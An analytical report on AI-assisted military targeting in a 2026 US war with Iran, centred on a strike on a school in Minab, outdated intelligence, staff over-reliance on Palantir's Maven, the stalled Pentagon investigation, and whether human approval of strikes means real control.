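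The role of Anthropic's Claude, the model at the centre of the contract dispute, is less clear. Lyngaas's sources said that tools such as Claude sifted data far faster than people could and flagged potential targets for commanders. War on the Rocks goes further, stating that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report, notes that journalists also reported Claude's use in an earlier operation, Absolute Resolve. None of these accounts explains whether Claude summarised intelligence reports, ranked sites that people had already chosen, or found new ones. Operators would have to look in different places to discover that a summary had left out a sentence mentioning a school or that a ranking had put a weak target first.

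### What the pace of strikes implies

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, but people may have had longer to think about each target, because planners had drawn up lists before the war started and many people work at the same time. For example, fifty teams working round the clock could spend 72 minutes on each of 1,000 targets.

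The war continued at a slower average pace, with 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. However, War on the Rocks reports that the Maven programme now claims to have raised the pace of targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day, and that intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour. The same fifty teams would have about 14 minutes for each target at 5,000 a day, and three minutes at 1,000 an hour. Three minutes may be enough to confirm that a radar hasn't moved since yesterday, but it probably isn't enough to find out what a building is now used for.

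General Michael Kurilla, who commanded American forces in the region until 2025, said that Central Command had built a system able to attack over a thousand targets every 24 hours. Public figures cover capacity and strikes, but not how many proposed targets the reviewers rejected. If they rejected 400 for every 1,000 they approved, the review probably had an effect, but if they rejected only five, either the proposals were excellent or the review was weak.

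### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Livingstone reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) that the building was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The school had once been inside the base's perimeter, and accounts of when a wall first separated the two range from 2013 to 2017. By 2018, satellite images showed the school's brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

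Death counts also vary. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people died, while Bloomberg reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quoted an Iranian-American journalist who said nobody outside the regime had confirmed the figures. UN investigators have since put the toll above 150.

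| Claim | Who supports it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles destroyed a working school and killed many children | UN investigators, Iranian officials, photographs | Established |
| A wall had separated the school from the base for years | Satellite images | Established |
| American forces fired the missiles | UN investigators and anonymous American officials | Very likely, but Washington hasn't publicly accepted it |
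| The target data were out of date | American officials, in several reports since March | Likely |
| Some staff relied too much on the AI in Maven | Anonymous officials involved in the inquiry | Alleged, in an unpublished report |
| Software recommended the school for the first day | Nobody has made this clear | Unknown |
| The approving commander saw a recent image | Nobody has made this clear | Unknown |

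In March, ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) relayed the first allegation, from a New York Times story, that Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. ARY News overstated the Pentagon's finding by writing that it had accepted responsibility, because the finding was internal and preliminary, not a public admission.

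In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation gave Bloomberg a longer list of causes. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The order for an overwhelming first attack left less time to finalise targets. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the teams that work to prevent civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the site, although such reviews had become routine. The officials also said that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

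This does not show that AI chose the school. The site had been classified as military for years before it was entered into Maven. According to the officials, people failed to correct the record and then assumed that software would catch the error. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. *US senator calls for stronger human oversight of military AI*, an undated ABNA24 page from the Iranian agency ABNA, quotes Senator Kirsten Gillibrand as saying there was no reason to believe that AI had been involved in targeting in Iran at all, though she wanted to know for certain. She has since cited Bloomberg's reporting in her demands for the report.

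### An alert that never came

If the officials are right about Maven, the staff made an error of omission, and there was no alert for an explanation method to clarify. The staff needed a sentence in the documentation such as "Maven does not check whether intelligence about a site is current." Bloomberg's sources couldn't say why the staff had expected Maven to do this. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract states.

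It would also have helped if the display had shown when an analyst last examined each site, because a commander could then have asked for a new image of any site that nobody had checked for, say, two years. But Maven could not have shown the analyst's remark from 2019 unless someone had connected the two systems. Similarly, the Patriot crews' screens in 2003 couldn't show aircraft that other units had tracked but not reported to them.

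Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some. Staff now have good reason to expect alerts, so they need to know how many old records the function misses. Suppose it finds 70 in every 100, and staff find 50 on their own. If staff keep looking, and their misses are independent of the software's, the two together find 85. If staff stop looking, the function still finds 70, which is more than they found before. But a unit that used to find 80 would do worse if it relied on Maven alone.

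UN investigators concluded in September that American forces had not done "everything feasible to verify" the target, the legal standard as worded in Article 57. They didn't need to settle what Maven did to reach that conclusion. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that they also saw reasonable grounds to believe this strike and another in Lamerd were war crimes. Their report is not binding, and no court has tested it. Their case on feasibility still seems strong, because commercial satellites had photographed the football pitch eight years earlier.

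### Where the investigation stands

Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial inquiry had found American forces likely responsible for the school strike in Iran. Hegseth later announced that Central Command had appointed a general from outside the command to investigate, and promised to share the truth "when we have it". In July, Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) that Democratic senators wanted the findings within a week. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report from the same month that the Pentagon had delayed a separate review of the intelligence.

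Bloomberg's sources said that by September the report had been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that in October Hegseth's advisers were planning to hold it back until after the November elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official told the paper's source that the investigation was still going on. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the department to hand over the report within 30 days of completing it, but this will achieve little if the department can keep calling it incomplete.

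The government had still not named a cause by 22 November, according to *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), published on 72news.ru, a Russian site that relays The Atlantic. The same article reports that the Pentagon had refused to let Senator Chris Murphy visit the base in Qatar that houses a Central Command headquarters. The Times of Israel's *Trump denies reported plan to sack ‘bad ass’ Hegseth as defense secretary* notes that Democrats take control of Congress in January and will then be able to open their own investigations. They might begin with *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026), which lists questions to ask officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

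### Does an approval button prove control?

On 16 September, a few days before Bloomberg's account appeared, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a congressional hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, argued that an approval button doesn't prove that anyone is in control.

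The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, the official page for the hearing, lists the other four witnesses as coming from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and the University of Massachusetts. It lists no one from the Pentagon or Palantir, so neither answered Mysyshyn there. Hegseth had given the Pentagon's position to a Senate committee in the spring: "We follow the law and humans make decisions." He added that AI was not making lethal decisions. A Pentagon official told CNN that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool.

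Hegseth and Mysyshyn could both be right, because he was talking about who makes the decision and she was talking about how meaningful that decision is. If a commander approves a strike on the school in Minab because it is labeled a naval facility on the screen, a human has made the decision and is responsible for it. But the commander has no control over the error unless something on the screen, or someone in the room, gives them a reason to doubt the label. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that an investigation would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system involved. That depends on what the commander knew about both.

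The Pentagon could test this in an exercise by adding 20 sites with out-of-date classifications to a list of 500 and counting how many reach the final stage. It could then repeat the exercise with less time for review, or with the date of each site's last image shown on screen. If 18 of the 20 got through, a person's approval would not be evidence of control.

### What a comparison would need

None of these reports shows whether Israel or the United States would have made fewer mistakes without AI. Outdated records had already misled planners in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after target databases failed to show that the embassy had moved to that site.

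Attacking more targets can also lead to more mistakes, even if each target is more reliable. Suppose staff working by hand would have attacked 4,000 sites with an error rate of 2%, making 80 mistakes. With software, they attack 13,000 with an error rate of 1%, making 130. The software halves the error rate but leads to 50 more mistaken strikes, so its supporters and critics could both cite accurate figures.

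Shereshevsky considers the increase in targets a deeper risk than automation bias. The law allows armed forces to attack lawful targets but doesn't oblige them to, and in the past they often attacked fewer than they could have lawfully because they couldn't find or process more. He and Yuval Shany argue that software removes this limit. In his example, people identify 100 targets in a year and an AI system produces 50 in a day. All of them could be lawful, so making the system accurate and its outputs clearly explained would not reduce this risk. He describes this as theory and leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would have destroyed less without such systems.

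A fair comparison would need a few hundred strikes of the same kind, some on targets that software had proposed and some on targets that staff had found without it. For each strike, investigators would need to know who checked the target, what they looked at and what was really there. The Pentagon should have records of who checked and what they looked at. Finding out what was there takes the kind of civilian harm teams that Hegseth cut. The department's inspector general, whose May 2026 review Oliverio cites, would be better placed to make the comparison than Central Command, which carried out the strikes.
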